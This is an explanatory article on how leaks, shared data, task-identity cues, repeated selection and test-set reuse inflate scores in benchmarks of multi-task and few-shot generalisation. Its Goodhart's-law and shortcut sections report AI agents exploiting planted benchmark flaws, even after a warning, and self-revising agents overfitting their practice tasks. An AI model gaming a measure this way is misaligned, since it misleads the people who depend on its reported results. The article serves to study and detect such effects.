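# Shortcuts, shared data and task-identity leakage in benchmarks of multi-task generalisation

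## What a score on unseen tasks is meant to measure

Multi-task generalisation is the ability of a machine-learning model, after training on many tasks, to do well on tasks or examples that were not in its training. A task is a problem with its own inputs, correct outputs and measure of success, such as telling five kinds of animal apart in photographs or predicting whether a compound dissolves in water. Researchers measure this ability with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a scoring rule. They train the model on some of the tasks and keep others, called held-out tasks, for testing. They use the score on held-out tasks to predict how well the model will do on new tasks in practice.

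A score on held-out tasks can overestimate how well a model will do on new tasks, for reasons that have little to do with the model's ability. How far to trust the score depends on how new the held-out tasks really are and on what else in the benchmark could have led the model to the right answers.

### Photographs, drug assays and instructions

Few-shot image classification means sorting pictures into classes after seeing only one or a few labelled examples of each. *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* (Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) introduced a version that much later work has used. Its dataset, miniImageNet, has 100 classes of 600 images each from the photograph collection ImageNet, with 80 classes for training and the other 20 for testing. A typical task has five classes. The model receives one labelled photograph of each class, and these labelled examples are called the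 support set. It must then label further photographs of the same classes, called the query set, and its score is the share it gets right. Guessing gives 20%. The model trains on a long series of such tasks, each with a fresh draw of classes, so that it gets practice at learning from a support set. This is called meta-learning.

*Modeling Industrial ADMET Data with Multitask Networks* (Kearnes, Goldman and Pande, 2016) describes a different arrangement, in which one neural network learns 22 drug-research assays from the company Vertex. An assay is a laboratory test, for instance of how well a compound dissolves or how quickly the body breaks it down. The input is 1,024 bits that encode a molecule's structure. All 22 tasks share the network's inner layers, and each has its own output block, which classifies the molecule as active or inactive. The network learns each assay from that assay's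 own training measurements, without a support set, and is tested on compounds that the company measured later.

A language model usually receives its task as an instruction, which serves the same purpose as the support set in tasks with photographs. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) rewrote 62 text datasets as requests in plain English, such as to translate a sentence or to judge whether a film review is positive. They trained a language model further on these requests, then tested it without worked examples on kinds of task left out of that training.

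### New examples, new tasks, new families

A good score can support any of three claims. The weakest is that the model handles new examples of a known task, such as when the drug network predicts the solubility of a compound that was not in its training data. A stronger claim is that it handles new tasks from known families, where a task family is a group of tasks that share a source, a format or a skill. The strongest is that it handles tasks from new families.

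A test that Vinyals and colleagues ran on the full ImageNet collection covers all three. The format is always five classes with one labelled photograph of each.

| Classes in the test | Claim it bears on | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classes that the network trained on | New examples of a known task | 97.0% |
| 118 classes held out at random | New tasks from known families | 93.2% |
| 118 classes of dog, with no dogs in training | A new family | 58.8% |

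A score of 93% on "unseen classes" is a fair estimate of the system's accuracy on everyday objects outside the training data, and slightly low for the classes it trained on. It may be 34 points too high for a collection drawn entirely from a family missing from the training data, such as dogs. Some of the drop on dogs must come from difficulty, since five dog breeds look more alike than five classes drawn at random, and Vinyals and colleagues suspected that training on such dissimilar classes had prepared the network badly. But a network trained on every class, including dogs, got about 99% on all these tests, so the pictures could be told apart.

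Published papers use "unseen" and "held-out" in different senses. Piao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?*, define held-out tasks as new instances of a kind of task the system has practised, such as new spreadsheets after practice on other spreadsheets. *Biologically Inspired Coordination of Parameter Selection and Update Strength* (2026) distinguishes "unseen data" from "unseen task" and warns that its unseen tasks can share broad types and domains with the training tasks. Wei and colleagues thought it too lenient to count a text dataset as unseen whenever that particular dataset was missing from training, as some earlier work had done. They sorted their 62 datasets into twelve clusters by type of task and counted a dataset as unseen only if its whole cluster was missing. They still had to judge whether clusters were too similar to each other,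 and when they tested on logical inference between sentences, they also removed the paraphrase cluster for that reason.

*Are We Really Doing Few-Shot Learning?* (Galan-Cuenca, Saval-Calvo and Gallego, 2026) compared few-shot models with and without earlier training across eight image datasets. Earlier training raised accuracy by an average of 33.41 percentage points when it used other classes from the same dataset, and by 23.75 points when it used a different dataset. Nearly ten points of the gain therefore depended on data from the same source as the test, although no class appeared in both the earlier training and the test. The gap varied a good deal, and on everyday photographs it was only two or three points. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues call it an optimistic bias, which seems right for a user who has no data from the same source. A user with plenty of labelled examples of neighbouring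 classes can reasonably expect the larger gain.

*Unified Work Embeddings* (2025), on matching jobs with skills, reports the levels separately, with results for an unseen set of target labels, an unseen task and an unseen classification scheme. Readers therefore don't have to guess which claim a single average supports.

All of this assumes that someone knows what the model trained on. Many few-shot systems start from an image encoder that someone else trained. *Query-Conditioned Prototype Adaptation for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning* (2026) points out that its held-out miniImageNet classes may not be new to its encoder, which trained on ImageNet, because miniImageNet is a part of ImageNet. Similarly, Wei and colleagues' split keeps a task family out of the instruction training only, so the family may not be new to their language model, which had already trained on a large body of web text.

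### Where inflation comes from

Inflation is the difference between a model's measured score and the score it would get on tasks that are new in the intended sense. Its size depends on how much of the test a leak affects and how much the leak raises the score on that part.

A shortcut cue is a feature that predicts the answer in a benchmark but not in the situations the benchmark stands for. Piao and colleagues studied software agents that practise on a set of tasks and repeatedly revise their own written guide. On one benchmark, the agents had to write analysis programs for biomedical data, and a checker inspected the output files. One guide had a rule to create a summary file when the task required one. A later edit changed this to "always". The score on the practice tasks rose by 5 points, and the score on new tasks fell by 5. The new tasks exposed the bad rule because they did not share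 the pattern that made it work on the practice tasks. If they had shared it, both scores would have risen and the rule would have looked like an improvement.

Shared samples are a more mechanical problem, in which the same example, or a close copy, appears on both sides of a split or in several tasks. Triantafillou, Zhu and colleagues (2019) joined ten image collections into one benchmark, *Meta-Dataset*, and found that 43 photographs in ImageNet were also in the collection of birds. They removed the duplicates from ImageNet. Otherwise a model could have trained on a photograph and then been given it again in a bird task that was supposed to be new. The 43 photographs would probably not have changed the average score much, but checking each collection separately would have missed them, because the overlap was between two collections that different people had assembled.

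Task-identity leakage is information that lets a model recognise a known task and recall its solution instead of working it out from the support set or the instruction. In few-shot classification, the answers are only numbers from one to five, and what each number stands for is supposed to change from task to task. In *Meta-Learning Requires Meta-Augmentation*, Rajendran, Irpan and Jang (2020) kept the numbers fixed during training on miniImageNet, so that a given class always had the same number. A network can then memorise each class's number and predict from the query image alone, ignoring the support set. Accuracy on new classes was 30%. When the researchers kept the same groups of classes but shuffled the numbers, it was 43%. Shuffling makes the tasks mutually exclusive, which means that no single fixed function can solve them all, so the network has to use the support set. In this case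 the leak was in the training tasks, and testing on new classes revealed it. If the test tasks had also been recognisable, memorising would have raised the score.

People can also inflate scores on a clean benchmark through the way they use it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. Goodhart's law is now better known in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies the law to AI benchmarks and lists the usual routes to inflated scores as training on public test items, selective reporting, and tuning to the raters' taste.

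The self-rewriting guides are a small-scale example of the law. The practice score was a fair measure of a guide until the methods began to rewrite guides to raise it. Piao and colleagues counted 21 finished guides that had improved on their practice tasks. Five kept the whole improvement on new tasks, thirteen kept part of it and three kept none. In the worst case, the gain on new spreadsheets was 15 points smaller than the gain on the practice ones. A public benchmark can stop being a fair measure in the same way when research groups repeatedly keep whichever method or variant scores higher on it, even if nobody cheats.

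### Risks that come with having many tasks

A careful split between training and test examples deals with most of these problems when there is only one task, but information can still leak in a multi-task benchmark even if each task is split carefully.

Training and test data can overlap across tasks. In the drug data, the same molecule may appear in several assays, and related assays give related results. Suppose each assay has its own cut-off date, with earlier measurements used for training and later ones for testing. The training data for one assay may then come from after the test period of another, even though each split looks sound by itself. The network has then learned from results that nobody could have had when the test measurements were made. Kearnes and colleagues describe this leak and its remedy, a single cut-off date for all the assays.

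A model trained on several tasks can also tell them apart. The wording of an instruction, the format of the answers or the look of the images may be enough to show which training task a question resembles. According to Rajendran and colleagues, both the model that makes the predictions in meta-learning and the procedure that adapts it to each new task can overfit the training tasks.

The number of tasks is also far smaller than the number of examples. Kearnes and colleagues had about 280,000 measurements but only 22 assays. Wei and colleagues had twelve clusters, and two of the ten collections in Meta-Dataset are kept entirely for testing. If scores have variance τ² between tasks, and results on single examples have variance σ² within a task, then the average over n independent tasks of m examples each has variance τ²/n + σ²/(nm). More examples per task shrink only the σ² term. If the standard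 deviation between families is 15 points, the standard error is at least 4 points with twelve families and nearly 11 with two, however many examples each family holds.

The tasks also have to be independent for this to work. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) assumes that the n tasks in a test are independent draws from one distribution, and derives a guarantee that tightens by a factor of about √n. Benchmarks tend not to meet this assumption. The 20 test classes of miniImageNet can be combined into 15,504 different five-class tasks, and an evaluation may use thousands of them, but they all reuse the same 20 classes.

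*EvoMoSkill* (2026) tests agents in a simulated household on whole task families left out of training, which is a demanding form of the test. The two families have 17 and 18 test tasks. The agents solved at most three fewer tasks in each than when training included the family, and the study concludes that procedures from other families remain useful. That may be true, but three tasks out of 17 is almost 18 percentage points, and a test of that size is too small to distinguish a small loss from a serious one.

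### When a model may know which task it faces

A model can legitimately be told which task it is performing if it will also have that information in use. For example, a chemist who wants to know whether a compound will dissolve knows which assay the question is about and can read the answer from the right output block. However, a network with 22 output blocks has none for a twenty-third assay, so its score measures performance only on new compounds in known assays.

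Instructions are legitimate for the same reason. Wei and colleagues note that without one, nothing specifies which task the model should perform on the text. In one comparison, they replaced the instruction during training with a label naming the task and the dataset, such as a particular set of French translations. A user would ask for a translation into French, but hardly any user would name the dataset, and a model that depends on the name may be relying on patterns specific to that dataset. A clue is legitimate if it will still be available, and still mean the same thing, when somebody uses the system. A support set passes this test by design because whoever brings a new task also supplies the examples, while a fixed numbering of classes fails because new classes arrive without such numbers.

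Kearnes and colleagues count a link between one task's training set and another task's test set as a leak only if the link is unrealistic. A company that starts work on a protein very similar to one it has already screened has the earlier results, so a test that lets the network learn from them is fair.

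## Theory: how leaks and repeated selection raise a score

A few simple formulas show which quantities determine how much a leak or a selection effect adds to a score. Because real benchmarks only partly meet the formulas' assumptions, the formulas are better for judging whether a problem could add about one point or ten than for correcting a published score.

### Leaked tasks in an average score

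Suppose that a share λ of the test tasks has leaked into a model's training. Let G be the model's score on the clean tasks and L its score on the leaked ones. Then

measured score = (1 − λ)G + λL,

and the inflation is λ(L − G). With G = 40, L = 90 and a fifth of the tasks leaked, the measured score is 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 90 = 50, ten points more than the model would get on new tasks.

A leak of this size can reverse a ranking. Suppose a second model has trained on none of the test tasks and scores 45 on clean and leaked tasks alike. It scores five points higher than the first model on new tasks but five points lower on the benchmark. The models tie when 40 + 50λ = 45, so one leaked task in ten cancels the better model's lead. If both models had trained on the leaked tasks and scored 90 on them, the second would score 54 on the benchmark and the first 50. The ranking would be correct, but both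 scores would be about ten points too high.

The formula is arithmetic, but treating L − G as the effect of the leak assumes that the leaked tasks are as hard as the clean ones. If the first model would have scored 60 on the leaked tasks without the leak, its average would have been 44, and the inflation would be six points rather than ten. The formula also treats every task as either leaked or clean, and it assumes that training on the leaked tasks does not improve scores on the clean ones.

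### Copying labels from one task to another

A model can gain from shared samples even if nobody has trained it on the test labels. Take two tasks with two classes each, such as two drug assays that label molecules active or inactive. Suppose that 60% of task B's test items appear in task A's training data, and that the two tasks' labels agree on 85% of those. A model that copies A's labels where it can, and guesses on the rest of a balanced task, has an expected accuracy of

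0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 71%.

A model that scores 71% by predicting assay A's label on the shared items has learned nothing about how a molecule's structure relates to assay B. It would still rank above a model that had learned this relation well enough to be right 65% of the time on any molecule. Strong disagreement between the tasks is just as useful as strong agreement. If the labels matched on only 15% of the shared items, predicting the opposite of A's label on those items would also give 71%.

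The calculation assumes that the model can recognise the shared items and knows how A's labels relate to B's. The model can easily recognise a molecule that always has the same input bits, and it can learn the relation from molecules in both training sets. Whether the 71% is inflated depends on how the model will be used, as with the protein screens of Kearnes and colleagues. If new compounds will normally arrive with a result from assay A, the copying is legitimate.

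Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, built a version of this leak for numerical predictions. In one of their synthetic tasks, many samples come from the same source, such as one user or device, and each has the target

y = βᵀx + b + noise.

Here x is the list of features, βᵀx is the part of the target that a model can learn from them, and b is an offset specific to the source and unrelated to the features. A model that uses only the features cannot predict b, so its squared error is at least the variance of b plus the variance of the noise. A model that averages the training targets from the same source recovers most of b, so its error is close to the variance of the noise alone. This advantage disappears on new sources, which have no training targets to average.

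A second task uses near-duplicates instead of shared sources. Seven AI agents worked on these tasks, and language-model judges decided which runs had exploited the planted leak. In those runs, the root-mean-square prediction error was a median of 1.005 higher on data without the leak than on the public test. In the other runs, the difference was 0.012. The judges could see both errors, so these figures don't validate their verdicts, but they show how large a gap such a leak can produce.

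### The best of k methods

Selection can inflate the winner's score on a benchmark without any leak. Suppose that k methods are equally good, with true accuracy p, and that a team tests each on the same n items. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 2.5 points for 400 items and an accuracy near 50%. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the winner's score exceeds its true accuracy on average by

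z(k) × √(p(1 − p)/n),

where z(k) is the expected value of the largest of k independent standard normal draws. For 20 methods z is about 1.87, so the excess is 1.87 × 2.5, or about 4.7 points. The team would report 54.7% for a method that gets 50% on fresh items.

z(k) is at most √(2 ln k). For any t > 0, exp(t·z(k)) is at most the expected value of exp(t × the largest draw), which is at most the sum of the k separate expectations, k·exp(t²/2). Taking logarithms gives z(k) ≤ (ln k)/t + t/2, and minimising over t gives the bound. The excess therefore grows slowly with the number of methods, and falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of items.

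| Independent methods tried | 400 items | 1,600 items | 10,000 items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 2.9 points | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 20 | 4.7 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 6.3 | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 8.1 | 4.1 | 1.6 |

The same thing happens if one developer tests many private variants of a model and publishes the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) simulates this with up to 50 variants on a public chatbot ranking, and shows that a weaker family of models can overtake a stronger one with only a single submission.

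Methods usually resemble each other, which makes the excess smaller. If the errors of any two methods have correlation r, each error is the sum of a part shared by all the methods and a part specific to that method. The shared part, which can arise because the test happens to contain many easy items, moves every score by the same amount and so does not affect which method wins. The excess depends only on the specific parts, whose standard deviation is √(1 − r) times that of the full error. With r = 0.75, the excess falls from 4.7 points to 2.3.

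Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, measured this resemblance for 66 ImageNet classifiers. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent. Only one was right on the other 15%, rather than the expected 38%, which for equally accurate classifiers means a correlation of about 0.6. That would reduce the 4.7 points to 2.9.

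In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) derived how much selection inflates the top score when a group of tied models with correlated scores leads the ranking. The inflation is approximately δ/√N for N test tasks, where δ is the expected maximum of normal variables with the same variances and correlations as the tied models' scores on a single task. They assumed a fixed set of models and tasks drawn independently from one distribution. By resampling the tasks of 14 benchmarks, they estimated that the top scores were between 0.09 and 3.86 points too high, with the largest error on a benchmark with 81 models and only 50 tasks. To test the correction, they picked winners on a random half of each benchmark and scored them again on the other half. The winners' original scores were off by 2.38 points on average before the correction and by 0.73 after it.

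Xu and colleagues estimated that selection added 0.9 points to the scores of two systems tied at 79.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks. The simple formula would have given almost 5 points for the 173 systems in the ranking, but most of them were too weak to win by luck. Xu and colleagues could not clearly separate the top 13 systems, and 13 equally good, independent systems would give about 3 points. Correlation and real differences among the 13 probably explain most of the gap between 3 points and 0.9. An estimate based only on the number of entries on a leaderboard can therefore be several times too high.

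### Fewer independent items than the benchmark lists

The n in these formulas counts independent items. Items that share a passage, a molecule or a source tend to be right or wrong together, so they carry less information than their number suggests. The usual correction is the design effect, which Leslie Kish introduced for surveys in 1965. If the items come in groups of m, then

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ, and effective sample size = n / (design effect).

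The intraclass correlation ρ is the share of total variance that lies between groups. When ρ = 0, every item counts in full, and when ρ = 1, each group counts as one item. If the groups are tasks, then ρ = τ²/(τ² + σ²), where τ² and σ² are again the variances between and within tasks. The average score then has the same variance as before.

If the 400 items in the earlier example come in 20 groups of 20, with ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 and the effective sample size is 138. The standard error rises from 2.5 to 4.3 points, and the expected excess of the best of 20 methods rises from 4.7 to 7.9 points.

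Tasks that share examples need the same treatment, with the shared example as the group. MGSM asks the same 250 school mathematics questions in ten languages. If every language counts as a task, there are ten tasks and 2,500 items, but a model that cannot solve a problem in French will often fail at it in German too. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, computed the standard error from the 250 groups and got 1.62 points, while the formula for independent items gave 0.86. The square of the ratio is a design effect of 3.5, so the 2,500 items give about as much information as 700 independent ones. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error was three times the one that formula gave, and the effective sample size was about 1,000.

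Grouping can be much more severe when a program generates many variants of each question. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on maintaining industrial equipment, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule and an average ρ of 0.896. Its design effect is about 40, so its roughly 5,000 questions are equivalent to about 130 independent ones. Accounting for grouping raises the 95% margin of error on a score of 75% from 1.2 to 7.5 points, and the benchmark can't distinguish between the three leading models.

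The formula assumes groups of equal size, but *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) considers the average size a reasonable substitute when sizes differ. The formula corrects only the variance, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) warns that putting the effective sample size into an exact formula for counts of successes is only a first approximation. With few groups, the estimate of ρ is poor, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) finds that intervals built from clustered standard errors can fail on small benchmarks. Confidence intervals have a related problem in few-shot papers that count thousands of tasks drawn from one small pool of classes.

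### Reusing a test set

The calculation for the best of k methods assumes that the methods were chosen before anyone saw a score. In practice, researchers see a score and then decide what to try next, which can make the error much larger. The largest error among k scores is of order √(log k / n) when the methods are fixed in advance, but it can reach order √(k/n) when each choice can depend on earlier scores.

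*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on a competition leaderboard that reaches this rate. The participant submits k lists of random answers to a two-class problem, keeps the lists that score better than 50%, and submits their majority vote. Each kept list matches the hidden labels only slightly more often than chance, but voting combines these small advantages. With 1,000 random lists and 4,000 hidden labels, a normal approximation gives the vote an accuracy of about 61%, compared with about 52.6% for the best single list. On any other labels, the vote is right half the time.

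A researcher can get a similar result without meaning to cheat. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 held-out examples and 10,000 features, all random noise. The analyst kept the features that correlated strongly enough with the label, and with the same sign, in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the held-out examples, although its true accuracy was 50%. The analyst's only mistake was using the same held-out examples to check the features and to compute the final score.

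*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) had shown earlier that n examples are enough, in principle, to answer a number of adaptive questions exponential in n. But the procedure would take far too long to run, and under standard cryptographic assumptions no efficient procedure can answer many more than n² such questions. The practical methods avoid this limit by answering an easier question.

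Thresholdout, the method in the 2015 paper, controls the analyst's access to the held-out set. The analyst asks for the average of some quantity, such as a classifier's accuracy. Thresholdout computes it on both the training set and the held-out set. If the two figures differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the training figure, and the analyst learns only that this figure is close to the held-out one. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out figure with random noise added and deducts one from a budget B. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

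The method guarantees that, with high probability, every answer is within a chosen tolerance of the truth until B questions have overfitted the training set. The number of held-out examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of questions and roughly with √B. The proof uses differential privacy, a limit on how much any single example can influence the answers. It requires that the held-out examples are drawn independently from one distribution and that the analyst has no other access to them.

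Blum and Hardt's Ladder is simpler and has a more limited guarantee. It publishes a new score only if the submission beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. The guarantee covers only the best score so far, whose error after k submissions is at most of the order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), however the participant chooses the submissions. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so with a margin of η the Ladder can publish at most about 1/η improvements. This limits the number of possible sequences of published scores, and therefore the number of submissions that could follow from them, enough for the proof to treat all those submissions as fixed in advance.

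These bounds are too loose for small benchmarks. With k = 20 submissions and n = 400 items, (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) is 28 points before any constant factor. With 1,000 submissions and 50,000 items, it is 7 points. Blum and Hardt also gave a version that sets its margin automatically with a significance test. They call this version mainly heuristic, and it showed only a small bias under the voting attack with 4,000 labels. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) added noise to the comparison and improved the rate from about 1/n^(1/3) to 1/n^0.4.

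The Ladder also depends on each participant having only one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test items needed for a given error grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. Multi-task leaderboards add another difficulty because they usually have a column for each task, and different methods can lead in different columns. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) extends the Ladder to benchmarks with many notions of "best". *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) considers AI agents that repeatedly revise themselves against one benchmark. It proposes revealing only whether each revision passed, and dividing an allowance for error among all possible sequences of these pass-or-fail decisions.

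Ordinary test-set reuse seems to do much less harm than the worst case allows. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* found little evidence of substantial overfitting in more than a hundred Kaggle competitions. One likely reason, which Blum and Hardt suggest, is that researchers who react only to clear improvements are in effect following the Ladder algorithm. The harm is also smaller when the tested methods resemble one another and when tasks have many classes. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, proved that the worst-case bias shrinks as the number of classes grows. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) relates overfitting by AI research agents to compression. A method that takes few words to describe can contain little information about a particular test set.

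The guarantees of Thresholdout and the Ladder apply only to new draws from the distribution that produced the test items. If a multi-task benchmark's test items come from twelve task families, a perfectly protected test set gives a reliable score for new items from those families, but does not guarantee that the score will hold for any other family.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Selecting the luckiest method is one of several ways that optimising a score can make it a less reliable measure. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four such ways in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. They write G for the goal and M for the measure, and consider someone who accepts only cases where M is above a threshold. On a benchmark, M is the measured score and G is the score on tasks that are new in the intended sense.

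In the **regressional** form of Goodhart's law, the measure is the goal plus noise, M = G + noise, so selecting for a high M also selects for lucky noise. Suppose a team picks the best of 20 methods by their average score over a set of test tasks, and that true quality and noise each have a standard deviation of 2.5 points across the methods. The winner will score about 6.6 points above the average method, and about 3.3 of those points will be real, so the team still gains by choosing it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this apparently the easiest form to beat, since a Bayesian can shrink the winner's score towards the average. That works if the noise is well behaved. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that normally distributed noise has only a weak effect, but that if the noise has a power-law tail thicker than the goal's, M and G are negatively correlated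 among the highest values of M. A leak that gives a few methods 30 extra points could have a similar effect, because those methods would fill the top places whatever their quality.

In the **extremal** case, the measure tracks the goal over the ordinary range, but selection pushes scores into a range where it no longer does. Among models that score between 40% and 70% on a set of familiar task families, a higher score may well go with better results on new families. Among models at 97%, most of the remaining gains may come from fitting ambiguous items and wrong labels, which does not make a model better on anything new. More test items from the same families would not help, because the relation between the measure and the goal has changed.

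The **causal** form occurs when someone raises the measure in a way that does not advance the goal. Suppose skill at following instructions improves a language model's score both on the benchmark and on new tasks. A team then trains the model to put its answers in exactly the layout that the benchmark's scoring program expects. The benchmark score rises, but results on tasks with other layouts do not change. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be both good and long, so a model trained to predict people's ratings may reward length. Selecting the answers it scores highly then yields longer answers that are no better.

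**Adversarial.** Another party responds to the measure in pursuit of its own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant recount the story of a colonial government in India that paid for dead cobras, which led some people to breed cobras for the reward. If a benchmark ranks models by their average score over ten task families, a developer who wants first place may train on the one family whose answers are public. Raising that family's score from 40 to 90 raises the average by five points. Automated researchers can also exploit flaws in a benchmark. Prasad and colleagues instructed agents to improve the public score, and judges classed 57% of the submitted solutions as exploiting a flaw. An explicit warning against such shortcuts lowered the rate by only six points.

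## Experiments in which the input reveals the task

A model that can identify the training task from the input may never learn to use a support set. Yin, Tucker and colleagues (2019) called this the memorisation problem in *Meta-Learning without Memorization* and deliberately produced it in several experiments with two kinds of meta-learning.

MAML, short for model-agnostic meta-learning, searches for good starting weights θ. For each task it adjusts them by a few gradient steps on the support set, which gives task-specific weights φ. With one step of size α on K support examples, the adjustment is

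φ = θ + (α/K) Σ ∇ log q(y | x, θ),

where q(y | x, θ) is the probability that the network gives to the correct answer y for input x. Training changes θ so that φ does well on the query set. A conditional neural process, or CNP, takes no gradient steps on a new task. One part of the network condenses the support set into a list of numbers φ, and another part predicts the answer from φ and the query input.

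Yin and colleagues define complete memorisation as

I(ŷ*; D | x*, θ) = 0.

Here ŷ* is the model's prediction, D is the support set, x* is the query input and θ is the trained weights. I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and the bar means "given". Once the query input and trained weights are known, the support set adds no information about the prediction, so replacing it with another task's support set would leave the prediction unchanged. MAML reaches this state when θ already solves every training task, because the support set then produces almost no gradient and φ stays close to θ. A CNP reaches it when its predictor does not use φ.

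Training error can still be very low, since it depends only on whether the answers are right. Suppose the task is to say how far an object has turned from its standard position. A network that trains on 50 objects can learn 50 standard positions, recognise the object in each picture, even a new picture, and answer correctly without the support set. But for a fifty-first object, only the support set shows which position is standard. In the same notation, memorisation does harm when I(y*; D | x*), the information the support set carries about the true answer y*, is much larger than the information the model uses.

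### Sine curves and rotated objects

In the simplest experiment, each task was a sine curve with a particular amplitude A. The model received a few points with y = A sin(u) plus a little noise, and predicted y at other values of u. In training, A took one of 20 values between 0.1 and 4. Both methods learned this easily. Yin and colleagues then added a one-hot vector to the input, with 19 zeros and a single 1 whose position identified the amplitude. In the test, A could take any value in the range, and the position of the 1 was random.

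In the version that was harder for MAML, the mean squared error on the test was 0.46 for MAML and 0.91 for the CNP. A penalty on information stored in the weights lowered these errors to 0.16 and 0.11. A fixed curve of average height would have an error of about 0.68, so the CNP did worse than a model with no adaptation. This happened because it still relied on a cue that had become random. MAML still takes gradient steps at test time, which partly corrected its predictions. The experiment shows that both methods will use a cue instead of the support set, but the test made the cue random, which guaranteed that relying on it would increase the error.

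The pose experiment has no artificial cue. Yin and colleagues rendered grey-scale images of 65 objects at random angles on a table, and used 50 objects for training and 15 for testing. For each task the model received 15 images with their angles, on a scale from 0 to 10, and predicted the angles in 15 others. The test error was 5.39 for MAML and 8.48 for the CNP. Always answering 5 would give an error of about 8.3 if the angles are evenly spread, so the CNP had learned nothing useful about new objects. The penalty on the weights lowered the error to 2.26 for MAML and 2.89 for the CNP. Standard defences against overfitting helped the CNP much less. Its error was 6.86 with weight decay, which keeps all the weights small, and 7.73 with a Bayesian method. Runs that memorised ended with lower training error than runs that learned to adapt, so choosing the run with the lowest training error would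 favour memorisation.

The size of the improvement is less certain than its direction. Rajendran and colleagues repeated the pose experiment and found that switching off weight decay reduced MAML's error from 5.39 to 3.74, which is more than half of the gap between MAML and the version with the penalty. They also had difficulty reproducing the penalised version's error of 2.26, even with the public code and the settings that Yin and colleagues suggested, and thought that some other setting might be responsible.

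### Accuracy before adaptation

Omniglot contains 20 drawings of each of 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets. In a standard test, the model sees one drawing of each of 20 new characters, numbered from 1 to 20, and must number further drawings of the same characters. Yin and colleagues gave every training character a permanent number. They did the same with the classes in miniImageNet, and tested on both datasets with one and with five support examples per class.

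They also measured accuracy on the training tasks with the starting weights θ, before any gradient steps on the support set. A model that relies on the support set should then score at chance, which is 5% with 20 classes and 20% with five.

| Test with fixed numbers | New classes: MAML | New classes: MAML with penalty | Before adaptation: MAML | Before adaptation: MAML with penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
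| Omniglot, 20 classes, 1 example | 7.8% | 83.3% | 99.2% | 5.0% |
| Omniglot, 20 classes, 5 examples | 50.7% | 94.1% | 45.1% | 5.0% |
| miniImageNet, 5 classes, 1 example | 26.3% | 43.6% | 99.4% | 20.0% |
| miniImageNet, 5 classes, 5 examples | 41.6% | 53.8% | 21.0% | 20.2% |

An accuracy of 99% before adaptation is strong evidence of memorisation, but accuracy near chance does not guarantee good learning, because a model can learn to use the support set in a way that fails on new tasks. In the last row, MAML was close to guessing before adaptation, yet its accuracy on new classes was 12 points lower than with the penalty. Rajendran and colleagues saw both failures on miniImageNet with fixed numbers, in runs that differed only in their random seed.

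Fixed numbers do not always cause failure. On Omniglot with five classes and one example, Rajendran and colleagues got 98.1% on new characters with fixed numbers and 98.7% with the usual shuffling. Their test was easier than the one with 20 classes, and they used accuracy on separate validation characters to decide when to stop training. They concluded that enough training data can prevent the problem.

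Testing a model before adaptation takes little effort and is still useful. *Online Task Adaptation via Self-Organisation* (2026) describes an image classifier that stores what it learns about a new task in a separate memory. With the memory empty, its accuracy was between 17.9% and 21.9% on every task, where guessing would give 20%. After one pass through the support images, its accuracy averaged about 48%, so nearly all of the accuracy above chance came from the support set.

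### Why memorisation can lower a score or inflate it

On tasks that are really new, memorisation lowers the score, as it did for MAML on new characters.

The same network got 99% without a support set when tested on the training characters with their permanent numbers. That score would overstate its ability to learn a character from one example by more than 90 points. Scores can be inflated in this way only if the model already knows or can recognise the test tasks. This can happen with puzzle solvers that learn an identifier for each puzzle, or with robots that can ignore the instruction because the scene reveals the task.

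### Shuffling labels and shifting answers

The usual remedy in classification is shuffling the labels, which makes the tasks mutually exclusive. For each training task, the researcher draws five classes and one of the 120 ways to number them, then labels both the support set and the query set with those numbers. Over many tasks, a picture of a dog has each number equally often, so a network that ignores the support set gets 20% accuracy on average.

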